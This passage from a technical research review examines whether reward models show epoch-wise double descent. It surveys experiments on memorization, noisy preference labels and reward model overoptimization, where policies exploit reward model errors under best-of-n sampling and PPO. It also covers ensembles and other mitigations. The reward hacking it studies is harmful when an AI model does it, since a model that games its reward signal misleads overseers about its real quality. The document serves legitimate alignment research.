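Language models are closer to reward models in architecture, though their training text has no wrong labels in the usual sense. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes models trained on a mixture of new text and a smaller set of text repeated many times. When repeated text made up 90% of the mixture and each piece appeared between 100 and 10,000 times, test loss fell, rose and fell again. When it made up 50%, the loss had a long plateau instead. The peak came as the models began to memorize the repeated text.

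Model size mattered here too. With 122 repetitions, models below about 100 million parameters performed almost as well as they would have been expected to without repetition, and only larger ones fell behind. However, the mixture always contained some new text, which may have helped the models recover, whereas a reward model trained repeatedly on the same comparisons gets no new data.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the entire dataset instead. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs, and estimated how much new text each repetition is worth. If U is the amount of distinct text and R the number of repetitions after the first epoch, the model learns about as much as it would from

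U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

of new text. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text and 16 epochs are worth 10.5, while no amount of repetition is worth more than 16. In one direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters ended with only 0.5% higher validation loss after four epochs on a quarter of the text than after one epoch on all of it.

The loss predicted by the formula can level off but never rise, whereas the actual loss rose midway through training in some models trained for 44 epochs. On a small dataset of 100 million tokens, it rose at around 200 epochs before falling again. On the same dataset, though, using roughly 20 to 60 times as many epochs and parameters as the standard one-epoch recipe gave the best results and cut the loss by more than half. A few dozen epochs can therefore help a lot or do harm, depending on the size of the model and the dataset.

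Pretrained text classifiers with noisy labels come closer still to reward models. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Tänzer, Ruder and Rei fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize names in text after adding wrong labels. Performance on new text was good after the first epoch, stayed flat for several more while the model largely ignored the wrong labels, and got worse once it began to memorize them. The paper describes no recovery after that, but training ran for far fewer than the thousands of epochs common in image experiments. The flat stretch suggests that a pretrained model can train for a few extra epochs without getting worse, even when many labels are wrong.

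### Image generators: steady loss, unsteady samples

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and then generates new ones by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps. Its test loss measures how well it removes noise from unseen images. Researchers measure the quality of its output separately, by the statistical distance between generated and real images.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tracked both the test loss and the distance between generated and real images during training. They had predicted that the two would fall together, then rise together once the model began to memorize. In a run with 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and a model of about 92 million parameters, the test loss did fall and then rise, but the distance fell, rose and fell again. For part of the run, the model had low training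 loss but generated images quite unlike the real ones.

They suspected that the model learns coarse structure and fine detail at different speeds, but splitting the loss by noise level revealed no clear pattern. They saw no double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger and more varied image collection. The final drop in distance isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that copies its training images also scores well on this measure.

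Test loss and image quality are a useful parallel to held-out accuracy and exploitability. Test loss, like held-out accuracy, depends on inputs chosen by someone else. The quality of generated images depends on where the model's own predictions lead over many steps, much as exploitability depends on which responses a policy finds by following the reward model's scores. The run shows that a measure of this second kind can rise and fall again without a matching change in test loss.

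*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* explains why long training can favor the wrong solution. As the networks got larger, the test loss fell a second time but stayed above its first minimum. The networks still tended to find smooth solutions, as large networks usually do, but this tendency led them towards a perfect description of the training images instead of the distribution those images came from. A second descent could similarly bring a reward model's scores closer to biased labels if annotators share a bias.

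### Robust overfitting

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Error under attack is the share of test images the classifier gets wrong after an attacker has searched for such changes. Developers can reduce this error with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images throughout training.

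In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that error under attack reached its minimum soon after the first cut in step size and then rose for the rest of training, while error on unaltered test images continued to fall. They called this robust overfitting. Someone who monitored only error on unaltered images would have kept training and ended up with a network that was easier to attack.

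In *Double Descent in Adversarial Training* (2021), Dong, Liu and Shang kept training for much longer and found that error under attack eventually falls again. They interpret robust overfitting as the early part of an epoch-wise double descent. They attribute this to a hidden form of label noise, in which an attacked image keeps its original label even though the attack may have made that label less certain.

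Nakkiran and colleagues found a related effect of model size. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths for 800 epochs on 25,000 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images. Error under attack peaked clearly at some widths, whereas ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 labels had produced no peak in ordinary error. Tasks that involve attacks may therefore need less label noise, or none, to show double descent.

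Exploitability resembles error under attack because both depend on a search for the network's mistakes. An attacker searches for a slightly changed image that the network gets wrong, and best-of-n sampling searches a set of responses for one with a high score.

The analogy has limits. An attacker stays so close to the original image that the right answer doesn't change, while a policy can move to quite different responses. The attacker also looks for the worst possible input, whereas best-of-n with a moderate n finds only mistakes that the starting policy makes fairly often. Most importantly, robust overfitting occurs in networks that train on attacked images, and reward models usually train on ordinary comparisons. Robust overfitting is good evidence that ordinary error can be a poor guide to errors that someone is searching for, but it doesn't show whether a reward model will become more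 or less exploitable, or when.

Measurements by Gamba and colleagues suggest how a second descent might make errors easier to exploit. They recorded networks' predictions on slightly altered copies of each training image. Networks that could only just fit the training set gave unstable predictions around each image. Much larger networks gave stable predictions, including around mislabeled images, where they confidently predicted the wrong label over a wide region.

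If a large reward model behaved this way, a single wrong label could raise the scores of many similar responses. A policy would find these much more easily than one odd response. Average accuracy could then improve while the remaining errors became more dangerous. This is speculation based on image classifiers, but an experiment with a gold reward model could test it by comparing scores around correctly and wrongly labeled training pairs.

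### Does double descent matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is an edge case with little practical relevance. Developers normally use regularization, including early stopping, which should remove the peak in test error. Studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show a peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar see value in by-products of the research, such as Heckel and Yilmaz's layer-by-layer step sizes, but doubt that double descent needs its own explanation.

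Their argument is about the number of parameters, and it is weaker for training time. "Early stopping" can mean two procedures. A developer can complete a long run and then pick the best checkpoint, which will come from the second descent if error is lowest there. Or the developer can end the run once validation error stops improving, and so miss a second descent that might have produced a better checkpoint.

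Early stopping doesn't always remove the peak, even in double descent over model size. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, choosing the best epoch removed the peak for a network trained on 3,000 collisions, but not for a deeper one trained on 150,000.

The absence of a peak in language models is also weak evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that most earlier large language models trained for a single epoch. Those models could not fit the same examples repeatedly, so their results give little guidance to a developer with 50,000 noisy comparisons who is deciding whether to train for two epochs or fifty.

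Jeffares and van der Schaar have a stronger case on whether it is worth training past the first minimum. Image experiments with 10% wrong labels gave conflicting results on whether the second minimum is lower than the first, and for the jets it was not. In the diffusion experiments, large networks with early stopping did better than networks of any size without it. A developer who stops at the first minimum will sometimes miss a better model, but these results leave it far from certain that there is one to miss, and looking for it takes a training run many times as long.

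### The conditions and how they compare with reward modeling

**Noise.** Stephenson and Lee could barely detect the effect in CIFAR-10 with 2.5% of labels wrong, but it was strong in most experiments with 10% to 30% wrong. Preference labels probably contain at least as many errors, and each error does more damage because there are only two possible answers. If 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct label is still 36 times as common as any particular wrong one. In a two-way comparison with 20% errors, it is only four times as common. So the percentages from image experiments don't carry over directly, and a reward model's labels may be noisy enough to make the second minimum worse than the first.

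**Model size.** In most cases, a network showed the second descent only if it was large enough to fit its whole training set, including the wrong labels. Modern reward models should easily meet this condition unless low-rank fine-tuning or strong regularization prevents it. But a network that meets it may still never recover, as happened with the five-layer network of Kubo and colleagues.

Reward modeling differs most from these experiments in training time. A network trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 128 images per update, gets about 1.6 million updates. A reward model trained for two epochs on 100,000 comparisons, with 64 per update, gets about 3,100. It would need 1,000 epochs to get as many updates as the image classifier.

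Pretrained models fit their data in far fewer updates than networks that start from random weights, so epoch count is a poor way to compare them. Training accuracy is better, because test error in most of these experiments peaked around the time the network finished fitting its training labels. A reward model that still misorders a fifth of its training pairs when training ends has probably not reached that point. If its held-out error rose during training, the developer couldn't tell from that whether a second descent was coming.

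## Experiments: accuracy curves of reward models over training

No published study appears to have tested a reward model for epoch-wise double descent. The closest evidence comes from researchers who, for other reasons, trained reward models for up to ten epochs. In most of these studies, held-out accuracy peaked after one or two epochs and then fell by a few points or stayed about the same. None reports a later recovery, but all the runs were far shorter than those in which image classifiers recovered.

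### The one-epoch habit

Most developers train a reward model for one epoch, a practice that goes back at least to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model was not very sensitive to the learning rate, but that training for several epochs quickly overfitted it and clearly raised its validation loss, so they used a single epoch. Anthropic and Meta did the same for their early assistants, and later papers often cite this early work instead of testing the number of epochs again.

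Labelers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted within a single epoch because it trained on the same response up to eight separate times. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. Their warning is therefore about how often a model updates on the same response, and it may be too strict for datasets in which each response appears only once.

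Much larger reward models are still trained for one epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on human preferences, and reports that one epoch gave better results than longer schedules. That is a good reason to stop after one epoch rather than two or three, but it is little evidence of what would happen after fifty.

### Accuracy after the first epoch

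In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models past the point where they performed best to see what the models memorize. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, using low-rank adapters of rank 32 with 22.5 million trainable parameters, about 2% of the model's total.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets of human preferences. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 language models on a 100-point scale, which gives 57,900 pairs. In COMMUNITY, about 770 people each picked the best of four responses from a single model, which gives 137,000 pairs. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models, each on preferences from a different four fifths of the people, so the held-out pairs came from people whose preferences the model had never seen.

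Validation loss and accuracy were both best after one epoch. By the end of the third epoch, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. Because accuracy also fell, larger scores alone can't explain the higher loss. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, the true declines would be four and six points, twice the measured ones.

Repetition within each epoch may have contributed, as it did in InstructGPT. COMMUNITY pairs the chosen response with each of the three others, so a model trains on that response three times per epoch and nine times in three epochs.

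Verhoeven and colleagues continued five runs to ten epochs. The training loss fell in steps, with a sharp drop at the start of each new epoch, which they interpret as a sign that the models had memorized the whole training set. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so late epochs could still change the models substantially. These runs are therefore the best existing candidates for a second descent. They report that longer runs had "substantially worse validation scores", but they plot only the training loss and the size of the gradients, so readers could not see a partial recovery in validation scores late in these runs.

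Low-rank adapters may have slowed the overfitting. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which models with adapters memorized less than fully fine-tuned ones at the same level of performance. They also ran a smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, which memorized slightly more and did barely better on unseen pairs.

### What the models memorized

A model can order a training pair correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorized that pair. To separate the two, Verhoeven and colleagues measured counterfactual memorization, which compares models that trained on a pair with models that didn't:

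memorization = P(correct order | pair in training set) − P(correct order | pair held out)

Each pair was in the training set of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. A pair's score is the average probability that the first group gives the correct order, minus the average for the second group. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.30, the score is 0.65, and the models could get the pair right only by training on it. Most pairs were easy and scored low, because models could learn the correct order from other pairs. For example, if the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is 0.02.

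The measure uses probabilities, so it also reflects changes in confidence. If a pair's score gap is 1 in models that did not train on it and 4 in models that did, the measure is 0.25, even though both groups of models order the pair correctly.

Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features of the responses that predict memorization. Their features explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY. These are associations, and the individual estimates are noisy because there are only five held-out models per pair, but some patterns were clear.

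The models had learned to favor longer responses and responses that comply with the request. They applied these rules to unseen pairs and had to memorize the exceptions, such as pairs in which someone preferred a refusal. The most heavily memorized pairs in PRISM often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word.

The reward models also memorized facts about how researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models favored the style of the language models that people usually liked, and memorized cases where people preferred a less popular one. In COMMUNITY, they memorized pairs from people recruited in a second round aimed at less educated participants.

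The third, more surprising pattern is that pairs with a strong human preference showed more memorization than close ones. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would do the opposite. Their setup may explain part of this, because the PRISM loss included a margin that depended on how strongly the person preferred the response, so it treated clear and close pairs differently. The pattern also appeared with the COMMUNITY loss, which had no such margin, although strength of preference in that dataset is estimated from other people's choices. Growing confidence on pairs that the models already ordered correctly could also produce the pattern.

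*APLOT* (Li, Feng et al., 2025) also argues that Bradley-Terry reward models overfit easy pairs. It subtracts a margin from the score gap inside the loss, and the margin is larger when the two responses have similar meanings and scores. For a pair with a gap of 1, a margin of 1 raises the slope of the loss from 0.27 to 0.50, so the pair has almost twice as much influence on the next update. This could help a model learn subtle differences, but if close pairs have the noisiest labels, it could also make the model fit wrong labels sooner.

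Memorizing that one person preferred a one-word answer doesn't help a reward model judge new pairs. Held-out accuracy would recover, producing a second descent in error, only if further training replaced many such exceptions with a general rule about when short answers are better. The three-epoch results show no sign of this.

### Runs in which accuracy held up

Another group of researchers trained reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for one, two and three epochs. They used either 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o or a curated set of 80,000, and tested the models on a benchmark with checked answers. The table compares the average scores.

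| Starting model | Comparisons | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 270,000 | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 270,000 | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 270,000 | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 80,000 | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 270,000 | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two epochs beat one in four of the five settings, so the usual practice of training for one epoch isn't always best. A third epoch never helped on average. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since two models with the same listed settings scored 0.9 points apart. At the highest learning rate, scores fell from the first epoch on. So the number of epochs matters less than how much the model changes in total.

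The scores either rise and then fall, or only fall. Both patterns are equally compatible with the first part of a double descent curve and with ordinary overfitting.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models for five epochs to study which pairs the models learn. It reports that held-out accuracy had not fallen significantly by then, but gives no curve. The test sets ranged from 1,600 pairs, too few to reliably detect a decline like the one on PRISM, to 10,000, enough to make such a decline fairly clear.

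Their analysis of the training pairs suggests why accuracy held up. From the second epoch to the fifth, the score gap on most pairs stayed close to zero and changed little. The models had evidently not fitted most of their labels, including the wrong ones, so they were probably still well short of any peak in test error.

In the few pairs with large score gaps, the longer response usually scored higher. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually favored the longer response. On WebGPT, a dataset of human judgments on long answers, always choosing the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time, and the trained reward model reached only 61.5%.

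### Eight epochs and added noise

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for eight epochs. Coste and colleagues, whose policy experiments are in the next section, trained theirs for five. Afsharrad and Zhou's data included the strength of each preference, on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their main method learns the boundaries between these levels along with the scores, so its loss isn't the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

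One of their datasets, HelpSteer2, has only 8,677 training comparisons, so eight epochs at 64 comparisons per update take only about 1,100 updates. That is fewer than a single pass through 100,000 comparisons would take.

On a second dataset, HelpSteer3, the model's accuracy at predicting the exact level rose to about 55% on held-out pairs and leveled off, while it reached about 85% on training pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues describe no decline. However, their cosine learning-rate schedule made updates smaller towards the end of training, and a model that can barely change in its last epochs will show neither a late rise in error nor a late recovery.

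Some of the runs by Afsharrad and colleagues got worse temporarily. The boundaries between levels moved in sudden steps, and the scores became less reliable during these moves. The team excluded these checkpoints when choosing a model. The pattern looks a little like double descent, but it involves boundaries that an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

They also observed the growth in scores that the theory predicts. Without a penalty on the boundaries, the scores of preferred and rejected responses in held-out pairs kept moving further apart throughout training. With a penalty, the scores stabilized.

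Their noise experiments are closer to the image experiments. They replaced a share of the HelpSteer2 training labels with random levels, trained for five epochs and tested on labels without added noise. A random level falls on the wrong side of a clear preference three times out of seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

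| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

Accuracy on the training labels also fell as noise increased, so the models were not memorizing the random labels within five epochs. They therefore had little chance to reach the peak in test error that memorization can cause. These runs had suitable noise and clean test labels but were too short to be a good test for double descent.

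In another version of the experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so this result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

### A sudden drop in loss within one epoch

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. After about 12.6 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss suddenly dropped and its gradients briefly became much larger. They call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

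The drop is better described as a sudden improvement in learning. It is not epoch-wise double descent, because the loss was already falling before the drop and the model never trained on the same pair twice. It is not grokking either, because there was no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Every pair was new when the model computed its loss, so the training loss already measured performance on unseen pairs from the same source. The drop came after only about 1,260 updates because each update used 10,000 pairs.

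The gradual changes in these runs are more relevant to double descent than the sudden one. Wang and colleagues split their validation pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter one. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer was preferred and 57% when the shorter one was. Accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs kept rising slowly as the model trained on more data.

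This is the clearest evidence so far that reward models learn useful features at different speeds, which the leading explanation of double descent requires. The models learn to use length first, and only much later learn whatever makes a shorter answer better. But Wang and colleagues' models learned the slower features from millions of new pairs, while Verhoeven and colleagues' models trained repeatedly on the same pairs and memorized the exceptions instead. It is still unknown whether many more epochs on a small dataset would teach a model the slower features.

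Test loss fell steadily on tests with deliberately flawed responses, but on tests of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences, it soon leveled off or rose for all model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss also rose on some difficult coding and science questions. No training data was repeated, so repetition can't explain these increases. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style in the subjective tests, since the models came to depend less on length while some judges continued to favor long answers. A rise in held-out loss can therefore also mean that the model is learning something that doesn't help it match the test labels.

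The best checkpoint also depended on the judge. Wang and colleagues used successive checkpoints to pick the best of 256 responses, then scored the chosen responses on two AI-judged benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, which favors long responses, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after training on 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

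### Was any run long enough?

The table brings these studies together with the smoothing experiments of Zhu and colleagues. Where it says "probably full", the researchers mention no adapters.

| Study | Parameters | Tuning | Training labels | Epochs | Metric | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verhoeven and colleagues | 1 billion | Low-rank | Human, noisy | 3, with five runs to 10 | Accuracy on new people's labels | Best after one epoch, then falls |
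| Singhal and colleagues | 7 billion | Low-rank | Human, votes or generated | 5 | Held-out accuracy | No significant fall |
| Epoch comparison | 7 to 8 billion | Probably full | AI-judged or curated | 1 to 3 | Benchmark with checked answers | Usually best after two epochs |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | Probably full | Human, some with added noise | 8, or 5 with noise | Held-out and benchmark accuracy | Rises, then levels off |
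| Zhu and colleagues | 125 million to 3 billion | Probably full | Sampled from a gold model | Several | Test loss and accuracy | Loss rises after one to two epochs |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72 billion | Probably full | Human | 1 or more | Overall results | Best after one epoch |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Probably full | Votes | 1 | Training and test loss | Varies by test |

None of these runs was long enough to rule out a second descent. Muennighoff et al. and Gamba et al. saw one in runs of hundreds or thousands of epochs. Pretrained reward models fit their data much sooner, so they may not need thousands of epochs, but ten could easily be too few. In the seven-layer network of Kubo et al., the second descent began after about 70 times as many epochs as overfitting did. At the same ratio, a reward model that starts to overfit after one epoch would begin to recover at about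 epoch 70. The ratio may be quite different for reward models, but much of the curve could be missing from these runs.

Test labels are the other weakness. Only the ten-epoch runs of Verhoeven and colleagues appear to have fitted their whole training set, and those runs were tested on the preferences of people who were not in the training data. Disagreement between people would shrink any recovery in measured accuracy. The runs tested on benchmarks with cleaner labels lasted no more than eight epochs, and none clearly reached the point where test error would be expected to peak.

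The compute required partly explains the gap. In the study that compared one to three epochs, each 8-billion-parameter model took 64 GPU-hours per epoch, so 70 epochs would take about 4,500 GPU-hours. The whole project, with about 120 such models, used 55,000. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on a few thousand comparisons for hundreds of epochs would take far less compute.

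## Experiments: what happens when policies are optimized against different reward models

Held-out accuracy is a useful guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling with a small n, but a much weaker guide to what happens under reinforcement learning or with a very large n. The effect of longer reward model training is harder to isolate because most of the relevant experiments compared reward models that differ in seed, data or starting model. The few that compared checkpoints either changed something else at the same time or covered only a short stretch of training.

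### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used open models to recreate the gold reward model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They used these labels to train five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, for five epochs (about 1,800 updates). The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

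The researchers then optimized against each reward model using best-of-n sampling from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with n up to 12,500 (8.4 nats). With clean labels, the five reward models had only slightly different validation losses. Optimizing against the one with the highest loss did not cause overoptimization, but optimizing against some of those with lower losses did.

With so few models and such similar losses, this could easily be chance. If only one of five reward models was not overoptimized, for reasons unrelated to loss, it would still have the highest loss a fifth of the time. A large difference in loss might be more informative. It is clearer that exploitability can vary a lot between runs with identical settings. A researcher who compared one checkpoint from epoch 5 with one from epoch 50 could mistake this variation for an effect of training time, so measuring an exploitability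 curve requires several seeds.

In a second condition, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate the usual level of disagreement between human annotators. Overoptimization in best-of-n was hard to see with clean labels but clear with noisy ones. Since the number of epochs was the same, wrong labels alone made the reward models easier to exploit. It is unknown when during training this happened, because they optimized only against the finished reward models.

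### Ensembles and retraining

Coste and colleagues also combined the five reward models into an ensemble, in three ways. The first averages the five scores. The second, worst-case optimization, uses the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose the five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another 1.5. Averaging ranks the first response higher, 2.0 to 1.5, because of a single outlier. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 1. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 0, because the first response's scores have a variance of 4.

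With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization in best-of-n, but the two conservative rules did not. Final gold scores were about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model when labels were noisy, and about 30% higher when they were clean. Even with noisy labels, though, the response selected with the ensemble had the higher gold score on only about 58% of prompts.

Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement. When the policy maximized the average score under noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO. The policy was evidently moving towards responses on which the models' scores differed. An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members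 share, and these five started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same wrong labels.

Retraining on new comparisons addresses some of those shared errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a similar design with four rounds of training. In each round, the gold model labeled 1,000 new pairs of responses from the latest policy. The researchers then trained a new reward model for five epochs, always from the same pretrained weights, and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

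Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. The best results came from training on the comparisons from all rounds so far. By the fourth round, this meant four times as many comparisons and updates, with the number of epochs unchanged. More updates on new data made the reward models harder to exploit, but this doesn't show what more passes over old data would do.

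### Checkpoints of increasing accuracy

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to a sweep over reward model training time. The task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, and separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. All were based on Longformer, a language model for long texts, and the researchers trained them for different numbers of steps. They then used PPO to train T5 policies of three sizes and scored the results with three separate reward models.

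| Quality judged | Reward model training steps | Reward model accuracy | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. We would expect this result if exploitability rises late in training while accuracy levels off, but there are other explanations.

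The result could be due to chance, because it compares the single most accurate reward model with the best of many others, and the settings list only one random seed. If ten reward models were equally good for training policies, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in ten. The evaluators are also barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, so a policy may have scored well partly because of the evaluators' errors.

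The design doesn't separate training time from accuracy either, since both increase across the checkpoints. It partly separates them from the scale of the scores. For relevance and factuality, the policy received fixed rewards, such as +0.3 or −0.3, so larger scores at later checkpoints would not by themselves have increased the reward. For completeness, the policy received a continuous score, standardized with one listed mean and standard deviation, so a checkpoint with more widely spread scores would have given larger rewards.

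The policies also differed in KL distance from their starting points. Training stopped if this distance passed a threshold, but policies could move by different amounts below it. The smallest T5 policy stayed closer to its starting point when trained with the best reward model for relevance than with the most accurate one, and moved further with the best ones for factuality and completeness. The differences in quality therefore don't show how exploitable each reward model is at a fixed amount of optimization.

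Some of these reward models may have trained for longer than those in the previous section. If each of the 3,853 training questions supplied one example and each update used eight examples, 5,730 updates would be about 12 epochs. The number could be much lower, because one question can supply several examples. Plotting accuracy and policy quality against epochs for several seeds would make this study far more informative about double descent.

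### A judge before and after training

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used generative reward models as judges to train policies to write short stories. A generative reward model reads two responses and writes which is better, either directly or after some reasoning. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it gives no score and doesn't use the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy repeatedly wrote two stories for the same prompt, the judge picked one, and an update made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner.

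A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on votes for Reddit stories, served as the gold standard. The results are in Elo points, which measure how often this judge picks one policy's stories over another's. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

When the policy and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy optimized against the trained judge peaked at a gold-judge rating of 802.8 at step 320, then fell to 501.5 by step 460. This 301-point drop means the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's stories about 85% of the time. Over the same period, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, so the policy was overoptimized. The policy optimized against the untrained judge peaked at 542.3, also at step 460, and so finished ahead.

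These results are weak evidence that training made the judge more useful at first but easier to exploit later. Ten steps before the final measurement, the trained judge's policy led by 577 to 414, and each result comes from a single run. The comparison also covers only two points in the judge's training, before and after, which is too few to reveal double descent.

A smaller experiment in the same study used seven checkpoints of the reasoning judge, from 0 to 300 training steps. The judge's accuracy rose throughout, from 59.7% at step 0 to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. Yet training against the step-250 judge produced a better policy than training against the more accurate step-300 judge. This is the most direct evidence so far that the best checkpoint for training a policy can be earlier than the most accurate one, although it also relies on single runs.

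The result can't be part of an epoch-wise double descent. At 16 prompts per step, 300 steps use 4,800 prompts, about a ninth of the training set, so the judge could not yet have overfit through repetition. If the difference between the last two checkpoints is real, it must have another cause, such as a growing mismatch between human-written stories and the policy's stories.

The choice of gold judge complicates all these results. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered directly produced higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings. The gold judge also answers directly and may share their preferences. Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare the best stories from two of these settings. It chose those from direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. In one of the two settings, the stories from the policy optimized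 against the direct-answer judge had a high Elo rating, but 94% of them opened with the same line.

### Ranking the same sixteen responses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which ran the comparison of one, two and three epochs described in the previous section, also tested how well reward models select responses. For each prompt, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from one policy. The prompts came from seven standard tests, mostly of math, coding, knowledge and reasoning, so most picks could be checked against correct answers instead of a gold model. The correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

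Every reward model chose from the same 16 responses, so the best possible choice was the same for all of them. If one reward model's best-of-16 result is three points lower than another's, its exploitability at n = 16 is therefore three points higher. The study includes four pairs of reward models whose listed settings differ only in the number of epochs.

| Comparisons | Learning rate | Epochs | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
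|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 | 0.000001 | 1 to 2 | 64.8 to 68.7 | 51.7 to 52.4 | 59.9 to 59.8 |
| 270,000 | 0.000001 | 2 to 3 | 60.0 to 59.9 | 52.2 to 51.2 | 60.1 to 59.6 |
| 270,000 | 0.00002 | 1 to 3 | 55.6 to 49.8 | 51.5 to 48.0 | 60.7 to 60.2 |
| 80,000 | 0.000003 | 1 to 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 58.5 to 57.0 |

In all four pairs, the best-of-16 result moved in the same direction as accuracy. Only the change in the third pair, where accuracy fell by 5.8 points and exploitability rose by 3.5, is clearly larger than ordinary variation. Two reward models with identical listed settings differed by 0.6 points in best-of-16 and 0.8 in PPO. The joint normal model predicts that the two measures will move together under light optimization, and these results are the best available evidence on how they move over epochs for standard reward models. But a best-of-16 policy is at most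 1.8 nats from its starting point, so the results don't show what would happen with a large n.

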